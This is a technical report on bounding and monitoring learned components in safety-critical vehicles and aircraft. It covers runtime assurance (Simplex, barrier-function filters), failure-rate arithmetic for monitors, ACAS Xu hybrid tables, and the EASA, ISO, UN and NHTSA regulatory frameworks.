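Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. They estimate that verification methods that compute approximate bounds can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in practical use have millions. Tests designed to activate as many neurons as possible are no substitute, because activating more neurons correlates only weakly with finding faults. Tests that imitate realistic data find more relevant faults but cannot rule out others. Even a perfect analysis of the network would leave out the uncertainty in its surroundings.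 Bensalem and colleagues therefore aim to show with high confidence that the failure rate is low.

Bensalem and colleagues do not expect a network to achieve a provable statistical guarantee alone, so they pair it with a monitor. The monitor groups past decisions into boxes according to the network's internal features and accepts a new decision only if it falls in a box with a good record. For example, a box with 300 correct decisions and no errors would have an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence if the decisions were independent. They also estimate how often new inputs fall into any known box. They leave combining the two estimates to future work, so their paper does not yet deliver the guarantee it proposes.

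Proofs for small controllers, such as those for ACAS Xu, contradict the general claim. Bensalem and colleagues could reply that Bak and Tran's closed-loop proof assumes ideal conditions, and that real environments are less orderly.

Uncertainty about the surroundings weakens statistical guarantees at least as much as it weakens proofs. If the weather becomes foggier but stays within the permitted range, a proof for that range still holds, while a failure rate measured in clearer weather may no longer be accurate.

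A correct statistical bound can also miss a dangerous case. If one of Bak and Tran's batches of 1.5 million simulations contained no near collision, the zero-failure bound would be 2 in a million. That bound is true for encounters with closing vertical separation, but it would not have revealed the failures that their backward search found.

Bensalem and colleagues' argument is much stronger for cameras, because nobody can write down the input region that a proof would have to cover. Designers can still combine measured error limits with a proof about the controller, as Waite and colleagues do, but the resulting guarantee is also statistical.

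## What keeps the system safe when the component leaves its bounds or has none?

A statistical bound allows for some failures, and a proof stops applying once one of its assumptions is false. In either case, another part of the vehicle has to keep it safe. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It can also protect a vehicle whose learned component has no bound, if the safety argument does not depend on that component.

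### The Simplex design

The usual design, called the Simplex architecture, has four parts:

- a learned controller, which drives the vehicle most of the time;
- a runtime monitor, which checks whether the vehicle is still within its bounds;
- a fallback controller, which does less but is simple enough to verify, such as one that only brakes;
- a switch, which gives control to the fallback controller when the monitor reports a problem.

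The switch must happen while the fallback controller can still keep the vehicle safe. Let S be the set of states from which it can do so, which is an invariant set for the fallback controller. If the monitor checks the vehicle every Δ seconds, the learned controller may stay in charge until the next check only if

every state that the vehicle could reach within Δ seconds is in S.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller needs 43.3 m to stop. A monitor that checks every 0.2 seconds has to switch to the fallback when the obstacle is about 50 m away, because the learned controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² before the next check. That would take the car 4.1 m closer and raise its stopping distance to 45.7 m.

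This argument's only assumption about the network is a limit on how hard it can make the car accelerate. It also assumes that the monitor has the true distance. If the monitor and the learned controller get the distance from the same network, both will act on any overestimate it makes.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge of the design because engineers must clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. During operation, its monitor computes which states the system could reach within a short time. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) warns that such calculations would be too slow for systems with many possible states.

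*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the design to a robot whose controller learned by trial and error to follow a path. With the fallback in place, the robot stayed within the required 0.9 m of the path. It did so even on sharp turns, but these produced worst cases that the reachability analysis had not covered, so there was no proof that the robot would stay within the limit there.

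### Filters that adjust each command

Handing over control completely is a drastic response to one command that is slightly too fast. A safety filter instead changes the command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x), where α is a positive constant.

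In words, the safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. When the margin reaches zero, it may not shrink at all, so a vehicle that starts in a safe state stays in one. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² over all u that satisfy the inequality.

For a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking of 6 m/s², a suitable margin is h = d − v²/12. This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − v·u/6. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter permits the following commands:

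| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Permitted command |
|---|---|---|
| 73.3 m | 40 m | Accelerate at up to 6 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | Hold speed or brake |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Brake at 6 m/s² |

Full braking keeps h constant, so it satisfies the inequality in every safe state. It has the same role as the fallback controller in Simplex. If the designers had used the distance alone, h = d, the inequality would have required v ≤ αd. Because no command can change the speed instantly, the filter could then reach a state where no command was permitted. The example ignores delays and sensor errors, which require extra margin in a real filter.

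### What monitors watch

A monitor can check the conditions around the vehicle, the component's inputs, its internal calculations, its outputs or the vehicle's state. These are examples for a network that finds the runway in camera images:

| What the monitor checks | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Rain and distance are within the permitted ranges | Failures in permitted conditions |
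| Unfamiliar inputs | The image resembles the training images | Failures on familiar images |
| Signs of model error | The network's internal values resemble those in past failures | New kinds of failure |
| Outputs | The runway does not jump between images | Errors that look plausible |
| Present and predicted states | The aircraft can still abort the landing safely | Errors in position or in the model of motion |

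*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often confuse unfamiliar inputs with inputs on which the model fails. A network may find the runway at an airport unlike any in its training data, then miss one at a familiar airport because the markings are worn. A detector of unfamiliar images would raise a needless alarm at the new airport and raise none at the familiar one, where the network fails.

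Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor on actual failures, meaning images in which an object detector had missed at least one person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. Training brings the two sets of features close together when the detector has found everyone and pushes them apart when it has missed someone.

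The detector found 64.3% of the people in all test images. In the images accepted by the monitor, which was set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found 84.5%. When three common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs replaced the monitor, the detector found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the accepted images. The monitor's advantage nearly disappeared on cartoons, sketches, scenes with bad weather and other unusual images, where the average was 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best of the three methods.

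These percentages are the share of people the detector found in accepted images, not the share of failures caught. Even in ordinary images that the monitor accepted, the detector missed more than one person in seven.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) directly measures how many failures its monitor, FAME, catches. FAME tracks objects over time and can detect, for example, that a nearby pedestrian has vanished from the perception system's output without leaving the area. In 100 difficult scenarios, the perception system failed 31 times without any internal warning, and FAME caught 29 of these failures. Its false-alarm rate in normal operation was at most 3.6%, with 95% confidence.

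The observed miss rate of 6.5% is quite uncertain because it is based on only 31 failures. If those failures were independent, the 95% upper bound is about 19%, three times as high. The paper attributes a missed failure to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but this does not change the accident rate.

### From a detection rate to an accident rate

Suppose a component fails dangerously once in 10⁴ hours and the monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the fallback always works, the remaining rate is

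10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or one in a million hours. This calculation is valid only if the developers measured the 1% on dangerous failures. A monitor that misses 1% of unusual inputs may miss far more failures than that. If half of the dangerous failures happen on ordinary-looking inputs and the monitor catches only a tenth of those, it misses

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 45.5%

of all dangerous failures. The remaining rate is then one in about 22,000 hours, 45 times worse than the first calculation suggests.

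To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous failures, developers need to test it on about 300 independent ones, and it has to catch them all. If one such failure happens every 10,000 hours, collecting that many would take about three million hours of operation. In practice, developers have to provoke failures in simulation or on a test track, and the result depends on whether these resemble the failures that happen in service.

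If the fallback itself fails in 1% of the cases where the monitor triggers it, the remaining rate roughly doubles, to one in 500,000 hours.

### Combining several monitors

Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent and either one can trigger the fallback. But if both depend on the camera, fog may blind them at the same time, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 10%. A second monitor also adds its own false alarms, each of which can trigger the fallback unnecessarily.

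*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a Collins Aerospace design that relies on different sensors. A network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, while three conventional monitors estimate its distance from the centreline. One uses GPS, one detects the painted line in the image, and one adds up measured accelerations. The system continually selects the monitor with the highest confidence. The accelerometer needs no outside signal, but its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 8 m after 40 seconds, so the system uses this monitor only when the other two are unavailable.

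To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues combine monitors to estimate whether a proof still applies. They first verify the closed loop under explicit assumptions, then build a monitor for each one. Each monitor outputs a probability that its assumption holds, calibrated so that when the output is 0.9, the assumption is true about 90% of the time. A formula then combines these probabilities into the estimate.

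For example, a proof about a braking car may assume both a dry road and an accurate distance estimate. If the monitors report probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that these assumptions hold, multiplying them gives a probability of 0.72 that both hold. This is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and rain can both make the road wet and make the camera less accurate. Without independence, the probability could be as low as 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The difference is small here but can be larger when the reported probabilities are lower. For 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.3 and the lower limit is 0.1.

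A vehicle can also remain safe after an assumption fails, in which case the alarm is needless. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore require assumptions whose failure usually leads to an accident. In tests on an underwater vehicle and a simulated car climbing a hill, their combined monitors predicted safety violations and were better calibrated than the individual monitors.

### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

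The ACAS Xu networks imitate a table, so engineers can look for their errors before the aircraft takes off. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) uses this to build a hybrid of network and table:

1. Divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines.
2. For each box, use a verification tool to check that every advisory the network can give there agrees with the table.
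3. Store the table's entries for all boxes that fail the check.
4. In flight, use the stored entry if the aircraft's state is in one of those boxes, and the network otherwise.

A simple lookup determines whether the network is wrong, so no monitor has to estimate this. The 2021 demonstration covered only a small part of the problem, in which each aircraft had one fixed speed and no time remained before the loss of vertical separation.

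Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied the idea to two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored the exceptions:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
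| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both hybrids agree with their tables at every grid point. Between grid points, the system rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate and the 2021 design checks whole boxes. Christensen and colleagues warn that a full-scale system would be much larger. Their horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft/s. With the full range of speeds, each network would have to cover about 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792.

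A network can agree with a lookup table in most states and still make many errors where they do the most harm. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the widely studied ACAS Xu networks with the lookup tables. The networks gave the same advisory in 92% to 99% of the states where the table advises no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of the states where it requires one. Some of this gap may come from a version difference, since these tables have ten values for the time to loss of separation and the networks were built for nine. Even so, a hybrid based on these networks would need its stored entries most often in dangerous encounters.

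Boniol and colleagues don't use a network. They turn each table into a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches share storage. This reduces each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB and preserves every advisory. The diagrams also run faster on average than the networks, but they omit the scores behind the advisories, so they can't handle several intruders at once. For a single intruder, though, they remove the main reason for using a learned component.

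Agreement with the table does not prove safety either. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the *Reluplex* study on the tables, and four of the properties failed for at least one of the five tables, so a network that reproduced the tables exactly would fail those four too.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces a robot's movements. No table lists the correct movements, and the possible scenes and instructions are too varied to specify as an input region.

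A filter can still limit some of the consequences. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, compute a barrier function from perception data as the robot operates. Their filter covers the whole arm and any object in its grip, and the model needs no retraining. On a set of simulated tasks, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more tasks.

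The remaining 8.8% is a lot for a method with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee applies only to obstacles the robot has perceived and to movements that match its model. Avoiding collisions also doesn't prevent every harm, since a robot can pour water over a laptop without touching it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier filters for such models, including one that enforces constraints based on what objects are as well as where they are.

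Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a more complete set of checks in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. The foundation model helps build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, their relations and the uncertainty about each, and must be able to output "unknown". Conventional software then reasons about this description, and the model never controls the vehicle directly. Verification determines which properties a monitor should check, and tests near known failures determine the thresholds at which it should intervene. For a minor violation, a shield rejects or modifies a single action. If the assumptions behind the model's use no longer hold, a Simplex switch transfers control to a verified controller.

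The weak point is the description of the scene. If it omits a pedestrian, the software can reason correctly from it and still drive into that person. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Zheng's work with a different group of researchers, tests one part of the approach in a system that chooses landing sites for drones. A small network labels the image, and the system turns the labels into a graph of regions and relations, such as "flat grass next to a road". Fixed logical rules then decide which regions are safe. A language model drafted the rules in advance and experts revised them, but no language model runs in flight.

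In 72 simulated scenarios, the system chose a safe landing site 61 times, compared with 37 to 57 times for four other methods. It chose a site in every scenario, so the other 11 choices were unsafe. One of the other methods chose a safe site only 53 times, but it declined to choose in nine scenarios and made ten unsafe choices. When a drone can fly on or wait, declining is much better than landing on a road. Another 100 trials, run on the type of computer the drone uses, measured speed and power consumption. None of the tests included switching to a fallback controller, which is the proposal's central safety mechanism.

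### Updates and continued learning

A bound on a network no longer applies once developers retrain the network, but Zheng and colleagues argue that the rest of the safety case can remain valid if the new component satisfies the same contract and its outputs keep the same meaning. If the update changes that meaning, for example by measuring distance from the camera instead of the bumper, several claims about other components may no longer hold.

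The developers also have to recheck the monitor after an update. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor, for example, uses the detector's internal features, which retraining changes. Even without an update, a change in the surroundings can make a monitor's threshold unreliable before anything dangerous happens.

A Simplex guarantee is less sensitive to updates because it relies on the fallback controller. If the monitor and fallback work regardless of what the learned controller does, a new network can't invalidate the proof, although it may trigger the fallback more often. Cofer cites ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft that aims to let developers update complex functions without recertifying the whole vehicle.

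Some components change their weights continuously during operation. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) studies drones that learn at three speeds. Individual drones adjust every 10 to 100 milliseconds, the group's coordination every few seconds, and the overall strategy every 10 to 100 seconds. Contracts limit the size of the updates.

Even small updates can add up to a large change, because a drone that updates ten times a second makes 36,000 updates an hour. Bychkov therefore requires that the weights be pulled back toward their original values, in addition to limiting each update. In a simplified version, each update keeps 99% of a weight's deviation from its original value and adds at most 0.001, so the deviation never exceeds 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If a deviation of that size can change a distance estimate by at most 1 m, an original proof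 with more than 1 m to spare still holds.

Bychkov proves that the swarm's total error stays bounded under such conditions, and calculates examples for 10 to 100 drones. This error measures how far the swarm falls short of its best performance, not how close it comes to a collision. For safety, a separate contract requires that learning never change a drone's safety response to dangerous inputs. Most of the original problem remains, because somebody would still have to define those inputs and enforce the contract.

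### Needless stops and missing fallbacks

False alarms can also cause accidents. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example raises one false alarm every 100 hours, which is 100 for each real failure. If one in 10,000 of the resulting needless stops leads to a crash, they add 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, as many as the failures that the monitor misses add. Making the monitor more sensitive could then increase the total risk.

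It helps if the system can respond with something milder than a full stop. Cofer's aircraft can slow down first, which shortens its stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Keeping the path-tracking robot safe lowered its average speed. After each switch to fallback mode, the robot also had to stay in that mode for 12.45 seconds, to avoid switching back and forth too quickly.

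Other vehicles can't reach a safe state immediately. An aircraft has to keep flying until its fallback controller finds somewhere to land. A car on a motorway has to find the hard shoulder before it stops. If a camera fails and it was the only sensor that could detect the shoulder, the fallback controller can't find it. Engineers then need to add a second sensor or keep the car off roads where stopping in the lane is dangerous.

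Learned monitors raise the same questions as the components they monitor. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* uses reinforcement learning for the switching decision, partly because that method is fast. A learned monitor is less of a problem if it can trigger the fallback earlier than a conventional check would but cannot override that check. Its mistakes then cause needless stops or missed warnings, but the guarantee still depends on the conventional check.

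This arrangement works only if a conventional check exists. Cofer asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for a taxiing aircraft, because GPS and a painted line are enough to locate it, but nobody has an equally simple check for whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step into the road.

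## Why do bounds matter for deployment, and what do regulators ask for?

Before a vehicle enters service, someone has to decide that the evidence for its safety is good enough. In aviation an authority decides, and for cars in the United States the manufacturer does. A bound defines where the operator may use the system, provides a failure rate for the safety assessment, and determines when the system must hand over control or stop.

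These uses depend on each other. Suppose the landing aid from earlier may give a dangerously wrong position without warning in at most one landing in 100,000, and an independent satellite-based check misses one in 1,000 of the network's dangerous errors. The network may then be dangerously wrong in

10⁻⁵ / 10⁻³ = 1% of landings.

Landings outside the permitted conditions use up part of this allowance. If the rain exceeds its limit in 2% of landings and the rain monitor misses a tenth of those, the network operates outside the permitted conditions in 0.2% of landings. No bound covers these landings, so a cautious assessor counts them all as errors. That leaves 0.8% for landings within the permitted conditions. The developers can demonstrate this rate at 95% confidence with about 370 independent landings and no dangerous error. If the monitor instead misses half of the landings in heavy rain,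 they use up the whole 1%, and no improvement to the network in permitted conditions can make the system acceptable.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that make decisions under human oversight (Level 2). Issue 2, from March 2024, contains objectives for each part of a bound.

Developers have to show that their data and tests cover the whole operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) interprets two of the objectives as requiring evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and calls this a significant engineering hurdle when there are many parameters. EASA says little about how to derive the domain, and Werner and colleagues set out to fill that gap.

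For performance, EASA wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Developers then check the limit with test data. Several formulas can produce such a figure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for n independent test inputs, gives

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with confidence 1 − δ. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If the model made no errors on those inputs, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 0.03%, about 40 times lower. Both figures are correct, but only the second would satisfy the landing aid's limit of 0.8%.

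For a model to be robust under the concept paper, its output should stay stable under small changes to the input, and it should cope with adverse conditions such as edge cases. During operation, the system has to monitor whether its inputs are inside the domain and its outputs meet the specified performance. Developers may use formal methods for some of this, but they don't have to.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA can make it binding through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for designs that the existing certification rules do not fully cover. One such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. EASA justified the condition by citing gaps in the rules on explainability and ethics, but it also imposes the technical objectives on data and learning.

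#### The proposed rules

In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which would turn this approach into detailed specifications. EASA drafted it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act.

EASA describes its main demands in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the flight-training industry. Organisations would have to define an operational domain for each system and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. They would also have to verify performance and robustness, then track measurable indicators in service and record any deviations. EASA would initially limit how critical a learned system's function may be. It would also prohibit learning during operation, so developers could change a model only by retraining it offline and following a documented change process.

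These rules are not yet in force. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA still had to respond to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, where a human may not be present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

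In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect drift in the data. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a role that is realistic when things go wrong.

The same EASA paper proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that the tool is reliable, if its outputs are fully and independently verified. For the drone proofs that Claude Code wrote and Lean checked, an authority could therefore concentrate on the checker and the assumptions instead of the language model.

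#### The missing standard and NASA's list

Even if the rules were final, developers would still need an agreed way to comply with them. DO-178C provides one for conventional aircraft software. Its counterpart for machine learning is a joint standard, called ED-324 by EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and ARP6983 by the engineering organisation SAE.

As of early December 2026, ED-324 is still unpublished. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's web page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information, worked use cases and a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are not due until mid-2027. The first developers to use ED-324 may therefore have to interpret it without official examples.

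NASA's list of evidence, written partly to help the US aviation regulator prepare its own guidance, shows what such a standard has to cover. Agogino and colleagues limit it to networks that developers train offline on labelled examples and then freeze. They want evidence about

- the requirements, including safety constraints and the intended operating environment;
- the data, which must be at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate;
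- the choice of learning algorithm, and the model's design and complexity;
- the model's performance during development, after training, and after conversion into the program that will run on the aircraft;
- the integration of that program into the component and the wider system;
- the verification of each of these.

Measuring performance again after conversion is sensible, because rounding and the order of operations can change a network's outputs. However, Agogino and colleagues don't say how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk, so a developer could complete the list with either 300 test landings or 300,000.

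### Standards and rules for road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of vehicle electronics, so it mostly doesn't cover a working camera blinded by low sun. That case falls under ISO 21448 (2022), "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

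Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting the conditions in which the system may operate, for instance by forbidding automated driving towards a low sun. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable residual risk, the risk that remains after these steps, and derives test targets from it.

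ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to the learned component. Developers derive safety requirements for the component from those of the vehicle, specify its input space and data, and argue that its remaining errors don't create an unreasonable risk. They also have to keep checking that argument after release. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard.

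UL 4600 is organised around the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the standard requires evidence and reasoning behind every safety claim. For example, a claim about the operating domain needs support for both the limits and the car's ability to detect when it reaches them. UL 4600 does not prescribe a particular test or failure rate, so its value depends heavily on how critically assessors examine the argument.

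#### A bound written into a regulation

UN Regulation No. 157, the first UN rule for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, is much more specific. Its original version, from 2021, allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. If another car cuts in front at a lower speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

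v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a delay before braking. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

This is an assume-guarantee contract for the whole vehicle. Developers can derive from it how quickly the perception system must detect the other car for the brakes to act in time. The regulation lets them choose how to achieve this, and the approval authority checks the result with documents, track tests and road tests.

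The regulation also requires a car at the edge of the domain to ask the driver to take over and to allow at least ten seconds for a response. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally ends with the car stopped and its hazard lights on.

#### Certification by the manufacturer

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, most of which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicle models before sale, but it can investigate them afterwards.

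On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) of the technical data behind Tesla's certification and how far it relied on treating some federal safety standards as inapplicable.

States can be stricter about where driverless cars operate. California's 2018 rules required manufacturers to disclose the operational design domain and to certify that the car could not drive itself outside that domain. How well such a rule works depends on how well the car can recognise where the domain ends.

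### Cars that did not recognise their limits

NHTSA has spent more than two years investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that people must supervise, can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. It opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in which cars had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA also set out to determine what effect Tesla's software updates had.

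On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this preliminary evaluation, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million. It describes the problem as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The suspected fault is therefore in what this report calls the runtime monitor.

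NHTSA took the latest official step on 2 July, when it asked Tesla for more information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still calls the failure "potential", so the regulator has not established a defect. NHTSA asks whether FSD alerts the driver early enough to respond. Giving a timely alert can be harder than detecting the fog. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 m in two seconds. If the warning comes only when visibility has dropped to 60 m, a driver who needs two seconds to take over may reach an obstacle before touching the brake. The monitor has to react while the camera's view is still clear, or the car has to slow down as visibility falls.

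In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, and the operator in the car was not watching the road.

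A visibility monitor could not have helped in the Tempe crash, because the conditions it would have measured were fine. The designers had left out the condition that mattered. Because of such omissions, ISO 21448 requires engineers to search for unknown scenarios as well as test known ones.

Stopping is not always safe either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the crash reports, and the Dutch approval file for the system is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a monitor stopped the cars needlessly or something else did.

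### Proof, tests or an argument

None of these texts requires a formal proof about a neural network.

| Text | Status | What evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance, but binding under a special condition | Tests, statistical bounds or formal methods |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Verified performance and robustness, then monitoring in service |
| NASA's evidence list | Advice | Tests and formal methods, with no minimum amount |
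| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Analysis and tests against the manufacturer's own targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | A safety argument, with the method left open |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | A safety case, with the method left open |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding in countries that apply it | Documents, track tests and road tests |
| US federal vehicle standards | Binding | The manufacturer's own certification |

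This flexibility partly reflects the limits of the available methods. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification research that concluded no single method is sufficient at all levels of criticality. Formal verification, runtime monitoring and design restrictions each satisfy only some of the objectives.

The National Academies are more pessimistic about proofs for perception. They say that formal methods can certify a network's robustness to limited changes in pixel values, but cannot express a requirement such as "there is a car in this image". They also judge that these methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. The proofs for a very large image network in the 2026 verification competition weaken the objection about size, but they do not show how to express requirements about what an image contains.

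The same report identifies a circular problem in the usual safety argument. A guarantee holds only inside the operating domain, so the car needs to detect whether it is inside. If the detector uses a learned component to recognise fog, it will make errors too. The report recommends designing for uncertainty. A car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down, which gives the camera more time and a closer view.

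The National Academies also consider continual improvement necessary for systems that work in places where new kinds of objects keep appearing. Engineers must collect data on each new kind of object, retrain the network and verify it again. EASA's proposed ban on learning during operation would still allow this, because the retraining happens offline. But it is hard to gather enough evidence for every new version. A developer who needs 370 clean landings for each version and releases a new one every month would need 4,440 a year, unless they could show that some of the old evidence still applied.

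### Do strict bounds cost lives?

Developers of automated cars often object that human drivers meet no such standard. If a car is already safer than the average driver, each year spent gathering more evidence leads to avoidable deaths. Kalra and Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study that compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives under nearly all of their assumptions, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

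The argument is a strong one against demanding near-perfection, but it works less well against a limit on the operating domain. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion miles in any weather. An automated car causes 6 in clear weather and 60 in fog, and 5% of all miles are foggy. The overall results would be:

| Who drives | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|
| People, in all weather | 10 |
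| The automated system, in all weather | 8.7 |
| The system in clear weather, people in fog | 6.2 |
| The same, but the car fails to notice half of the fog | 7.45 |

Even without a limit, the system is 13% safer than human drivers on average, and that average alone would justify releasing it everywhere. Keeping it out of fog saves another 2.5 lives per billion miles without delaying its use in clear weather. If the monitor misses half of the fog, the limit still saves half of those lives. The manufacturer can allow the system to drive in fog later, once it has evidence that this is safe.

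The comparison with human drivers is also a statistical claim, and it holds only for the roads, weather and software version covered by the data. A company that relies on this comparison therefore accepts that a bound is needed.

Aviation starts from a different position because accidents are already rare. EASA accepts that some uses of AI could reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods cannot, but insists that AI must not lower safety expectations. This could cause a long delay. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 systems before 2035.

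The industry's objection is strongest when an authority asks for a failure rate that no feasible test could demonstrate. A requirement of one failure in 10⁹ hours would exclude a camera-based system even if it prevented more accidents than it caused. Regulators can avoid some of this problem by limiting how much depends on the learned component, as EASA proposes. In the landing example, the independent check relaxed the requirement on the network from one error in 100,000 landings to one in 100, which a test programme can demonstrate.
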